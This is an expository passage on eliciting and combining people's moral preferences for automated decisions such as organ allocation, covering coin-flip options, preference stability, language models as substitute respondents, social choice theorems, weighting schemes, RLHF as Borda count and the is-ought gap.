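Most surveys force people to pick a patient. In a first study, McElfresh and colleagues asked 60 people to choose between patients in 15 pairs, and gave another 62 people the same pairs with the option of flipping a coin. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers.

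Discarding coin flips, or counting each as half a vote for each patient, did not give the same result as forcing people to choose between the two patients. When people had to choose, the more popular patient in each pair got 83 percent of the votes on average. When they could flip a coin, that patient got 89 percent with the flips discarded and 77 percent with the flips split. Analysts often assume that people flip a coin only when the options seem about equal, but if that were so, both methods would have matched the forced choice.

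Forced choices can make a slight preference look like a strong priority. When two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, people forced to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most would rather have flipped a coin. An analyst who saw only the forced choices would give one extra drink a week far too much weight.

People may decline to choose between two patients because the patients seem too similar, both seem too deserving to turn away, or each is better in a different way. Some people do not want to "play god". If the patients are nearly equal, a coin flip is a fair tie-break. If the surgeon is torn between two serious considerations, she may need more information or a discussion with colleagues. If she thinks she should not be the one to decide, the program should not treat her answer as a judgement about the patients.

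McElfresh and colleagues turned some of these reasons into models and fitted them to a larger set of answers. No model fitted everyone. The model in which people flip a coin when patients are similar fitted best for 27 percent of those who ever flipped one, and the model in which they flip when both patients are deserving fitted best for 21 percent. With only 20 answers to fit for each person, some of these matches were probably luck. A model that assumes, implausibly, that people flip a coin when the patients are very different still fitted best for 10 percent of people.

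### Asking again after several days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked small groups of participants the same questions about kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. According to the abstract, participants changed their answers to controversial questions about 10 to 18 percent of the time, but the detailed results are closer to 10 to 14 percent. Participants changed their answers more often on questions they found difficult.

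*Moral Change or Noise?* repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. They changed their answers between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the question. They were steadiest when seven of the eight attributes favoured the same patient. They changed more often on pairs like this one, in which the patients were otherwise identical:

- One patient had no children, did not drink, had no convictions for violent crime and was obese.
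- The other had three children, had one drink a day, had two convictions and was of normal weight.

Keswani and colleagues counted a change whenever someone departed from their own more common answer. On that measure, a person who answered the same question six times by flipping a coin would appear to change only about 34 percent of the time, so a rate of 20 percent is higher than it sounds. The rate also combines repeats within a session with repeats days apart, so it does not separate slips from slower changes.

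The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the two models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Two models fitted to 60 answers each will differ a little by chance, so Boerstler and colleagues used a perfectly consistent respondent as a baseline. But chance differences would not grow with time, so some people's priorities probably shifted.

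Instability made people harder to predict. Neural networks each trained on one person's answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable than for the 147 who were stable on both. A version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everybody's answers together had a gap of 5 points, but it made more errors than the personal networks for every group. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict random slips. But slips alone would not make a model worse over time, and in three of four tests, errors for the unstable group clearly increased with the number of questions since training.

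### Error, learning and a change of mind

Suppose the surgeon gives the liver to patient A on Monday and to patient B a week later. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Error.** She misread a chart on one of the days. The analyst should ask more questions and average over the answers, or use a method that tolerates noise.
- **Learning.** Working through more cases helped her see what she cared about. Her later answers are the better guide, and the analyst should give the early ones less weight or drop them.
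- **A real change of mind.** Her Monday answer was right for her on Monday, but she has since come to value something else. The analyst should use the new answers and plan to ask again, because she may change her mind again.

Averaging a stakeholder's answers is right only when they differ because of error. If her weight on urgency has moved from 0.6 to 0.2 for a good reason, the average of 0.4 is a weight she has never held. Always using the latest answer is also risky, because she may have been tired when she gave it. For programs that choose each question based on earlier answers, *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) recommends considering beforehand how much people's answers are likely to vary.

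Choices alone often cannot show why people made them. The more stable participants in *Moral Change or Noise?* relied on fewer attributes in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or become bored and taken a shortcut. The researchers concluded that surveys need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

The interviews show how people's reasons can help in interpreting their answers. One participant said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Two others changed their minds about dependants when the interviewer asked them to explain their views. These look like cases of learning, but they would have counted as inconsistency in a survey that recorded only choices. The hospital could show the surgeon both her answers and ask which she stands by, though she might then defend one just to seem consistent.

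### What people say and what they do

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. The hospital can look for it by comparing weights from the surgeon's survey answers with weights from her recorded decisions. A mismatch does not prove the survey is wrong, because the log may omit something she knew, such as a patient's insurance.

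Researchers cannot run this test on fatal crashes. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians. But the same people preferred to buy cars that protect their occupants, according to *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*. This suggests that approval should not be treated as willingness to act, although the buying preference was also only an answer to a question.

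Virtual reality comes closer to real action. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues put people in the driver's seat of a simulated car and made them choose which lane to drive in. Of the 189 people in the analysis, 182 hit one person to avoid hitting two, and the same number hit one to avoid hitting six. Most also spared younger people over older ones, and whether a victim was on the pavement made little difference.

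These choices show people's ranking but not their weights. A logit model would estimate the same difference in utility between one victim and two as between one victim and six, which would imply that the four extra lives had no value. More likely, nearly everyone found both choices easy.

The simulation also misled some participants. In some trials, they could avoid a group of people only by driving off a cliff. Some said afterwards that they had driven into the group because they expected the slow-moving car to injure people but not kill them. An analyst who looked only at the steering would think that they valued their own lives above several others. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports experiments in which the stated risk of injury likewise affected whether people programmed a car to save five pedestrians or its driver.

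The medium affects people's answers more in some dilemmas than in others. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers. In one pair of experiments, 70 and 63 percent of people pushed a man off a virtual footbridge to save others, while 20 and 10 percent endorsed doing so in a survey. But a driving study found little difference between virtual reality and text, possibly because steering a car feels less personal than pushing someone.

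People's actions are not always a better guide to their values than their answers. In another study that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, 32 drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility, and only 43 percent of those who had to choose between hitting one person and hitting five spared the five. The rest probably wanted to spare the five but did not have time to act on that preference, so a designer should not build their reactions into a car.

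### Refitting under other assumptions

The Moral Machine had collected over 30 million answers by October 2017, but it presents its dilemmas as a kind of game. In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) questioned whether people took it seriously or understood that researchers would use their answers, but did not show that the format had distorted those answers. Moral Machine players and the drivers in Faulhaber's study both favoured saving more people and younger people, so the format probably did not create these preferences, though it may have affected their strength.

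Sivill used Faulhaber's data to re-examine a model that Kim and colleagues developed for the Moral Machine. The model estimates each person's weights partly from their own answers and partly from a prior, an assumption about what weights people are likely to have. Under Kim and colleagues' prior, individuals' weights cluster closely around a group average.

An example shows why this matters. Suppose the surgeon's few answers suggest a weight on urgency of 0.30, give or take 0.10, and the average among her colleagues is 0.50. If the analyst assumes that surgeons typically differ from the average by only 0.05, the combined estimate is 0.46, and patient A gets the liver. If the analyst assumes that they typically differ by 0.20, the estimate is 0.34, and patient B gets it. The surgeon's answers are the same in both cases. (The calculation weights each figure by one over the square of its uncertainty.)

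Sivill's version of the original model predicted 82 percent of choices correctly. Allowing people's weights to vary more widely improved its accuracy. The best result, 85.5 percent, came from adding participants' answers to general ethical questions, such as whether protecting oneself should come before protecting others. The gains were modest and varied between parts of the data. Sivill did not report how the weights compared, but the predictions could only have changed because the inferred weights did.

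The hospital should therefore fit its weights under several reasonable assumptions. If A gets the liver under all of them, the choice of assumption does not matter for that case. If the decision changes, the hospital needs more answers from the surgeon. These would reduce the influence of the prior, though they could not separate her goals from mistakes she makes regularly.

### Language models as substitute respondents

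Language models can answer thousands of survey questions quickly and cheaply. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they could stand in for people. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, were given questions that people had already answered in kidney surveys.

The models usually agreed with most people when one patient was clearly the better choice, but often disagreed when there was a trade-off. People tended to put youth ahead of light drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits.

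The models' answers were also too uniform. Across 14 questions, people chose the less popular patient 17 percent of the time, while the models did so between 0.2 and 6 percent of the time. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when that was an option. They might therefore pass a repeated-question test more easily than people do, even if their answers led to the wrong weights. A hundred simulated respondents would mostly give the same answers, and many minority views would be lost.

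Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller language models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on each person's other ten. Training raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58 to 77 percent. A decision tree, a much simpler model that splits cases by one attribute at a time, did slightly better, reaching 78 percent after training on the same answers.

The trained models also remained poor at recognising when people would rather not choose. They missed more than 75 percent of the cases in which people flipped a coin, and when the models flipped a coin, the person had picked a patient more than 60 percent of the time. Dickerson and colleagues also cite work by Schröder and colleagues showing that small changes in wording can substantially alter the answers of even a model trained to imitate human judgements.

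Newer, more capable models may imitate people better. The hospital could find out only by comparing a model's answers with those of its own patients, staff and public on the trade-offs it has to make, so it would still have to run at least part of the survey that the model was meant to replace.

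## Combining the utilities of many people

The hospital may now have tested weights from surgeons, patients and members of the public, and few of them will match, but the program still needs one number for each outcome. Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and two of its theorems address how far this is possible. Harsanyi's theorem applies when preferences are given as numerical utilities, and Arrow's applies when they are given only as rankings.

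### Harsanyi's theorem and Arrow's theorem

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that three conditions leave only one way to combine numerical utilities:

- Each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The program's preferences satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the program. If some people prefer the first and nobody prefers the second, the program prefers the first.

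If everyone also agrees on the probabilities, the program's utility must be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

U = k1·U1 + k2·U2 + ... + kn·Un

Each k is positive and sets how much say one person has. The theorem does not determine the k's.

Other rules are possible if the designer gives up a condition. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) describe two in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*. One ranks outcomes by the smallest utility anyone gets, and the other by the product of everyone's utilities. If one policy gives two people utilities of 3 and 0 and another gives each of them 1, the first policy has the higher sum but the second has the higher minimum.

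Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two people gets the 3. Each can expect 1.5, so both prefer the toss to a certain 1. But one of them gets 0 however the coin lands, so a program that maximises the expected minimum would choose the certain 1 against both their preferences, which violates Harsanyi's third condition.

The second condition is easier to doubt. If two patients have equal claims to a liver, many people would rather toss a coin than simply give it to one of them. Under a weighted sum, the toss is exactly as good as either result, so its fairness adds no value. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection in 1967.

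Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1951, applies when people supply only rankings. Suppose there are at least three options, and the hospital wants a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one complete and transitive ranking. Arrow added three requirements:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, the rule does too. This is the weak Pareto principle.
- The order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
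- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

He proved that no rule can meet all of them. Majority voting, for example, can fail to produce a ranking. If one surgeon ranks three patients P, Q, R, a second ranks them Q, R, P and a third ranks them R, P, Q, then two of the three prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the conclusion of Arrow's theorem also holds for numerical utilities if nothing makes one person's numbers comparable with another's. The hospital can sometimes avoid this problem by asking a narrower question, namely how much weight each attribute should get. If urgency and years of life are the only attributes, a single number determines both weights. If everyone also prefers numbers closer to their own choice, the median choice beats every alternative in a majority vote. With three or more attributes, there is usually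 no set of weights that beats every alternative.

### Putting people on a common scale

Because a utility function has no natural unit, multiplying one surgeon's utilities by ten leaves her preferences unchanged but gives her ten times as much weight when everyone's utilities are added. The analyst therefore has to put the utilities on a common scale before adding them, and the choice of scale affects whose preferences count more.

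Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, mention several common conventions. With "unit range", each person's utilities run from 0 to 1. With "unit sum", each person's utilities add up to 1. The two can lead to different decisions, as in this example with three policies:

| | Policy X | Policy Y | Policy Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon, unit range | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Nurse, unit range | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
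| Total, unit range | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Surgeon, unit sum | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Nurse, unit sum | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Total, unit sum | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Policy Y wins under unit range, and policy X wins under unit sum. The nurse loses influence under unit sum because she likes two policies and has to divide her one point between them. Unit range has a different bias. It scales everyone's preferences to the same range, so a person who hardly cares about the choice counts as much as one whose life depends on it.

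Attribute weights raise the same problem. Suppose one surgeon puts all her weight on years of life, and another puts 0.8 on urgency and 0.2 on years. Each surgeon's weights add up to 1, and the average weight on urgency is 0.40, so patient B gets the liver. Some researchers instead scale each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1, which gives less say to people who care about only one thing. The second surgeon's weights then become 0.97 and 0.24, urgency gets 44 percent of the combined weight, and patient A gets the liver.

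Averaging raw logit coefficients would be harder to defend. Their size depends on how consistently a person answers, so the most consistent people would have the most influence on the average.

An analyst could also try to learn the combining rule from past decisions. Pardeshi and colleagues' motivating example is the choices that US health officials made about closing schools and restaurants during the Covid-19 pandemic. An analyst who knows how much each person gained or lost from each choice can compare the choices to infer whether the officials acted as though they were maximising the sum, the product or the minimum of people's utilities, or something in between. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people if the weight given to each person is known, and slightly faster than the number of people if it is not. The result would show whose interests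 the officials had favoured, which could be useful in an audit but would not justify continuing to favour them.

### Pooling answers, averaging weights and voting

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, distinguish three routes from many people's answers to one decision rule:

- **Pooling.** The analyst puts all the answers into one data set and fits one model, as Gros and colleagues did for automated vehicles.
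- **Averaging.** The analyst fits separate weights for each person and averages them, as Zilberstein and colleagues did for hearts.
- **Voting.** The analyst fits a model for each person, and the models vote on every new case.

Suppose that, of 100 people, 60 give urgency a weight of 0.35 and 40 give it 0.70, and everyone puts the remaining weight on years of life. The 60 slightly prefer patient B, by 0.08 on the utility scale, and the 40 strongly prefer patient A, by 0.34. To keep the pooled model simple, suppose the survey asks only about A and B.

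| Route | Result | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling, one answer from everyone | 60 of 100 answers favour B | B |
| Pooling, two answers from each of the 40 | 80 of 140 answers favour A | A |
| Averaging | Mean weight on urgency is 0.49 | A |
| Voting | 60 of 100 models favour B | B |

Averaging takes account of how strongly people feel, at least on the chosen scale, while voting counts only how many people favor each option. Pooling everyone's answers also involves a decision about whose views matter, though it may look purely statistical, because it gives people influence in proportion to how often they appear in the data. In the US kidney exercise, transplant professionals outnumbered patients and family members by more than six to one, so pooling the answers without adjustment would give them more than six times as much influence. An analyst can easily reweight the groups,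 but someone must first decide how much each should count.

In an early proposal, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) combined averaging and voting. Using answers that 1.3 million people gave to the Moral Machine, they fitted a model to each voter and averaged the models into one. When a car faced a dilemma, the averaged model would predict how the population would rank the options, and a voting rule would choose one.

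Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under two standard models of noisy choice, the option with the highest typical utility is an acceptable winner under all the common voting rules. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose between voting rules, but only because merging the models of individual people has already settled most of how their preferences are combined. According to Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Noothigattu and colleagues merged the models by averaging their weights. The merged model describes people scattered around a single set of weights, so it cannot represent two camps that want opposite things.

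### How averaging favours the majority

Feffer and colleagues studied a population of two groups, a majority and a minority, in which everyone in a group has the same weights. They treated each set of weights as an arrow with one dimension per attribute, and gave all the arrows the same length. Only an arrow's direction affects how it ranks options. Two arrows that point the same way agree on every comparison, and two that point in opposite directions agree on none. In between, if the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction:

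share of comparisons on which two sets of weights agree = 1 − angle / 180°

Suppose two groups, made up of 60 and 40 percent of the people, have arrows 170 degrees apart. When the analyst averages everyone's arrows, the two groups' arrows mostly cancel out, and the average points only 19 degrees from the majority's arrow.

Baharav and colleagues proposed instead using the angular mean, the direction that minimises the average squared angle to people's arrows. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean minimises the average squared straight-line distance to them. With two groups, the angular mean lies 40 percent of the way from the majority to the minority, at 0.4 × 170 = 68 degrees.

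| | Agrees with majority | Agrees with minority | Contested comparisons the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90% | 16% | 11% |
| Angular mean | 62% | 43% | 40% |

The last column uses Feffer and colleagues' measure, which counts only comparisons on which the groups disagree. They found that under the arithmetic mean a minority always wins less than its share of these comparisons, and that the shortfall grows as the groups differ more.

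Baharav and colleagues proved that the angular mean agrees with each group on at least as large a percentage of comparisons as the group's percentage of the people, for any number of groups. The key step is to show that the angular mean is never more than (1 − share) × 180 degrees from any group's arrow, where share is the group's fraction of the people. For a group of 40 percent, the limit is 108 degrees, which guarantees agreement on at least 40 percent of comparisons.

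This protection lowers average agreement. In the example, the average person agrees with the arithmetic mean on 60 percent of comparisons and with the angular mean on 55 percent. Deciding whether the minority's gain is worth this loss requires a judgment about fairness, which neither formula provides.

The problem is also much smaller when people agree on which end of each scale is better. Their weights are then all positive, and two arrows with only positive weights can be at most 90 degrees apart. At 90 degrees, the arithmetic mean matches a 40 percent minority's preferences in 69 percent of comparisons, and the angular mean matches them in 70 percent. The hospital should worry mainly about attributes that some people count in a patient's favour and others count against the patient.

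Both papers assume spherical symmetry, meaning that no direction in the space of attributes is more common than another. Real patients may not fit this assumption, for example if the most urgent ones also tend to gain the fewest years. Baharav and colleagues suggest that independent attributes expressed as percentiles satisfy it, but such attributes do so only roughly, because two of them fill a square rather than a disc. The angular mean still gave people their proportional share in simulations without the symmetry.

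The guarantee also holds only on average over many decisions. If two groups want opposite things and the program ranks two patients at a time, fixed weights will favor the same group every time. Baharav and colleagues proved that no fixed weights can guarantee proportional results within each batch of patients, although the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches get larger. A method called Proportional Sequential Borda can guarantee them by reducing a group's influence each time it gets its way. However, its rankings may not match any fixed set of weights, so they would be harder to explain to a patient.

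Counting all comparisons equally has another drawback for organ allocation. A hospital with one liver needs to know only who comes first, but a group could agree with most of the ranking and still be overruled every time on who that is.

Baharav and colleagues tested the methods on three real data sets, about car crashes, kidney patients and food donations. They reported how many times over each person received a proportional share. The table converts their results into the share of comparisons on which the worst-served person agreed with the ranking. The second version of each data set has only two attributes, which the researchers chose to make people's weights differ as much as possible.

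| Data | People | All attributes, either mean | Two attributes, arithmetic | Two attributes, angular | Two attributes, Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 137 | 81% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 22% |
| Kidneys | 404 | 33% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 19% |
| Food | 19 | 58% | 10% | 15% | 30% |

With all the attributes, people's weights were so similar that the two means differed by only about one degree, and the choice between them hardly mattered. With two attributes, the arithmetic mean gave at least one person less than a proportional share in the crash and kidney data, while the angular mean never did. But a proportional share for one person in 404 is only about 0.25% of comparisons, so someone with rare views can receive more than that and still lose almost every time.

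### Strategic answers

People who know how the analyst will combine their answers may exaggerate. Feffer and colleagues showed that under averaging, the majority can always report false weights that cancel the minority's influence, so the mean matches what the majority really wants. Whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither could gain by changing its answer, the majority wins every contested comparison. With groups of 60 and 40 percent, a stable outcome exists only if their true weights are less than about 138 degrees apart.

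Taking the median of each weight separately removes the incentive to lie in this two-group model, but the majority then wins every dispute even if everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and using that person's weights also removes the incentive to lie, and it gives each group a chance of deciding in proportion to its size. Freedman's kidney-exchange program did something similar when it drew a new set of weights for each arriving pair. Critics object that random selection leaves too much to chance in major decisions.

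People need some idea of how others will answer to exaggerate successfully. Exaggeration is therefore a small risk in an anonymous survey of hundreds of strangers, but a larger one when transplant hospitals with known interests take part in an official exercise.

### What pooled answers add up to

Developers of language models usually pool different people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit one scoring model to all the comparisons, typically with the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

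*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this procedure ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every option. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. Because everyone had compared every pair of the eight kidney patients, the earlier Bradley-Terry scores rank the patients by how many comparisons they won.

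Borda count ignores how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Suppose 80 percent of users each gain 1 point of utility from the other content, and 20 percent each gain 10 points from learning about the grants. Mentioning the grants gives the higher average utility, 2 points compared with 0.8, but 80 percent of the pooled answers favour the other content.

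Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose 55 of 100 people prefer patient B to patient A. Then a third patient, C, arrives who is slightly worse than A on both attributes. The 55 rank the patients B, A, C, and the other 45 rank them A, C, B. B's average win rate stays at 55 percent, but A's rises from 45 to 72.5 percent because everyone prefers A to C. A now comes first, although nobody has changed their preference between A and B. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models make this problem likely, since they can produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Developers can give less weight to responses that resemble others, but they then have to decide how to measure resemblance.

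The theorem about Borda count no longer holds when the scores must be computed from a few attributes. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a single weighted sum of those attributes, fitted to everyone's comparisons, can reverse a preference that everybody shares, which violates the weak Pareto principle. The result covers the Bradley-Terry model and many similar methods.

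A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose 60 of 100 people always favour the more urgent patient. The other 40 always favour the less urgent one, perhaps because very ill patients do worse after surgery. If two patients are equally urgent, all 100 choose the one closer to the donor. An analyst pools their answers to three questions and fits one coefficient for urgency and one for closeness:

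| Lead on urgency | Lead on closeness | Chose the patient with the lead | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 60% | 57% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 60% | 61% |
| 0 | 0.02 | 100% | 49.9% |

The logit model predicts a larger majority when the lead on urgency is larger. In the second question the lead is twice as large, but the split is still 60 to 40. The fitted model therefore has a negative coefficient for closeness, −0.18, compared with 0.76 for urgency. The patients in the third question differ too little for the answers to correct this mistake. As a result, the program would send the liver to the more distant of two equally urgent patients, against the wishes of all 100 people.

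People are rarely unanimous, but a method that can overrule a unanimous preference can presumably overrule a large majority too. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that never reverses a unanimous preference and ranks options mainly by how many others they beat in majority votes. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that produced fewer violations than the linear Bradley-Terry model on artificial and real data. A simpler precaution for the hospital is to check the fitted weights against every question on which people were nearly unanimous.

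Gölz and colleagues measured how much pooling can lower average utility. They defined a method's "distortion" as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. They assumed that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that people choose by the logit formula, in which a factor β sets how reliably choices reflect differences in utility.

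No method can avoid all distortion if each person supplies only one comparison. With β = 5, people pick the better option 99.3 percent of the time when the utility gap between the options is as large as possible, but for some populations every method still achieves at most about 40 percent of the best possible average utility. This happens because people almost always pick the better option once a gap is large, so their choices cannot show how much larger one person's gap is than another's.

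For large β, the unavoidable distortion is about β/2. RLHF's distortion is at least about twice that, and can grow exponentially with β when the developers also require the trained model to stay close to the original one. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the β/2 limit by looking for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a majority vote. For the three surgeons whose majority preferences form a cycle, it would pick P, Q and R with equal probability.

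These bounds show that more answers of the same kind would not solve the problem, but they describe the worst conceivable populations, so they don't show how much utility current chatbots lose. Halpern and colleagues report a more hopeful result. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out how different kinds of preferences are distributed in the population. With only one comparison each, developers can't tell an indifferent population from an evenly split one, because both produce 50 to 50 results. With two, the answers of a divided population show a pattern. If developers record which answers came from the same person, they can see the disagreement and choose openly how to resolve it.

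### Changing people's say from option to option

So far each person's say has been the same for every option. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) argues that it should sometimes depend on the circumstances. The paper describes a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The robot can save either the room on the left, which contains scarce insulin, or the room on the right, which contains an unconscious patient.

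The robot combines two moral views, weighting each by the share of the population that holds it. The first view, with a weight of 0.6, judges actions by their predicted consequences. The second, with a weight of 0.4, judges them by rules where rules apply and by predicted consequences otherwise. The robot's computer is too weak to predict consequences reliably, so the robot reduces the weight of any view that relies on a prediction. Both views rely on predictions in the left room, so their relative weights stay the same. In the right room, the second view relies on a simple rule about saving lives, so its weight rises to 0.87.

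| | Left room: weight | Left room: score | Right room: weight | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First view | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Second view | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.20 | | 2.61 |

The left room scores higher under both views, but the robot goes to the right. Szabo and Modgil proved that a broad class of methods can violate the weak Pareto principle in this way when they adjust the weights separately for each action. A weighted sum with the same weights for both rooms would never violate it this way.

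They compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall. This was mainly because a larger share of women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Szabo and Modgil conclude that violating the principle is not necessarily a fault, and that methods that ignore context are too limited.

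They are right that a unanimous preference deserves less respect if it rests on bad forecasts, but their example depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Subtracting 3 from both of the second view's scores gives 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, without changing that view's preferences. The totals become 1 and 0, and the robot goes left. The zero point of each person's scale can change the decision when the weights vary between options, but not when they are the same for every option. It would be safer for the robot to account for its doubts about the blockade in the probabilities and keep each view's weight constant.

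## Which source has the authority to set an agent's values

Suppose the hospital chooses a weight of 0.5 for urgency, and patient B loses the liver to patient A because of it. B asks why that number should decide who gets treated. The hospital could reply that its committee's decisions over the past ten years fit a weight of 0.5, or that 0.5 was the average answer in its survey. Both replies may be true, but they describe what people did or thought without explaining why the program should do the same.

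### From "is" to "ought"

Philosophers call this difficulty the is-ought gap. The hospital's two replies have the same structure:

| Source | Premise | Missing premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | The committee's decisions fit a weight of 0.5 on urgency. | The program ought to weigh patients as the committee did. | The program ought to use 0.5. |
| Survey | The people surveyed gave urgency an average weight of 0.5. | The program ought to weigh patients as these people would. | The program ought to use 0.5. |

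Neither conclusion follows without the missing premise, because both conclusions are about what ought to happen and the stated premises are not. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) give a cruder example in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, the inference that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest.

A survey still has this problem if it asks people what ought to count instead of what they would like. "Most people think urgent patients ought to come first" is a fact about people's opinions, and it could be true even if those people were mistaken.

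The hospital can add the missing premise, but must then defend it. Kim and his co-authors reject the broadest version of that premise, that machines ought to reflect whatever values people display, because people often behave badly and whole societies have accepted slavery. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users. Microsoft shut Tay down after some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages and it replied in kind.

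They also describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people. It behaved well because its designers had chosen suitable pedestrians for it to copy, so the standard of good behaviour came from the designers.

These examples refute the idea that a machine should copy everything people do. They do not refute narrower premises, such as that the program ought to follow the considered priorities of the people it affects, as long as those priorities do not discriminate. The is-ought gap therefore favours neither surveys nor records, but it does mean the hospital must explain why these people's answers, or this committee's decisions, should count.

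### Using principles as tests

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose a hybrid answer. Ethical principles determine what would have to be true for an action to be permissible, and observation determines whether it is true. One of their three principles is generalisation, which requires that an agent's reasons for acting would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted in the same way. They apply it to the software of a driverless ambulance:

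1. State the plan and its reason. The ambulance will use its siren and lights whenever they would get it to its destination sooner.
2. Derive a test from the principle. It must be rational to believe that sirens and lights would still save time if every ambulance used them on every trip, emergency or not.
3. Check the test against the facts. If other drivers would start to ignore sirens, the test fails and the plan is unethical.

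In symbols, where C is the reason, A is the action and a is the agent, the plan passes only if:

◇a P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒x A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

The arrow means that x takes the reason to justify the action, P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇a means "a can rationally believe that". Traffic records or surveys of drivers could help with the third step, but neither could replace the second.

The test also works for some transplant questions. It would forbid a doctor to exaggerate a patient's urgency to move them up the list, because if every doctor did this, the scores would no longer distinguish urgent patients from others, and exaggerating would gain nothing.

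But the test does not determine how much weight the hospital should give to urgency. Every hospital could use a weight of 0.5, or every hospital could use 0.3, without undermining anyone's reasons. Another of the three principles requires the agent to choose the plan with the highest expected utility among those that pass the other tests, so the agent must already have a utility function. Kim and colleagues say that utility must be something the agent is rationally committed to valuing, such as happiness, and not simply what people prefer. That requirement still does not settle how much saving A from death this month should count against giving B ten more years than A would get.

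Their third principle, respect for autonomy, has a different weakness in that it ignores how likely a possible harm is. In one example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car that has another car close behind it. Kim and colleagues conclude that the driver must brake, because failing to brake is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans, while braking might not cause a crash. By their reasoning, braking would pass the test even if a crash were very likely, though most people would want the size of that risk to matter.

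Kim and colleagues do not defend the principles themselves, and refer readers to the philosophical literature. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, raises a political objection to any ethical view that designers fix in advance: only the people who chose it have had a say. (He is not the Baum who wrote about the hospital robot.)

### The Moral Machine and the German rule

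The public preferences recorded in the Moral Machine survey conflicted directly with an official principle. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to the survey website chose whether a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone should stay on course or swerve. Each session had 13 dilemmas, almost all drawn from about 26 million possibilities. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally.

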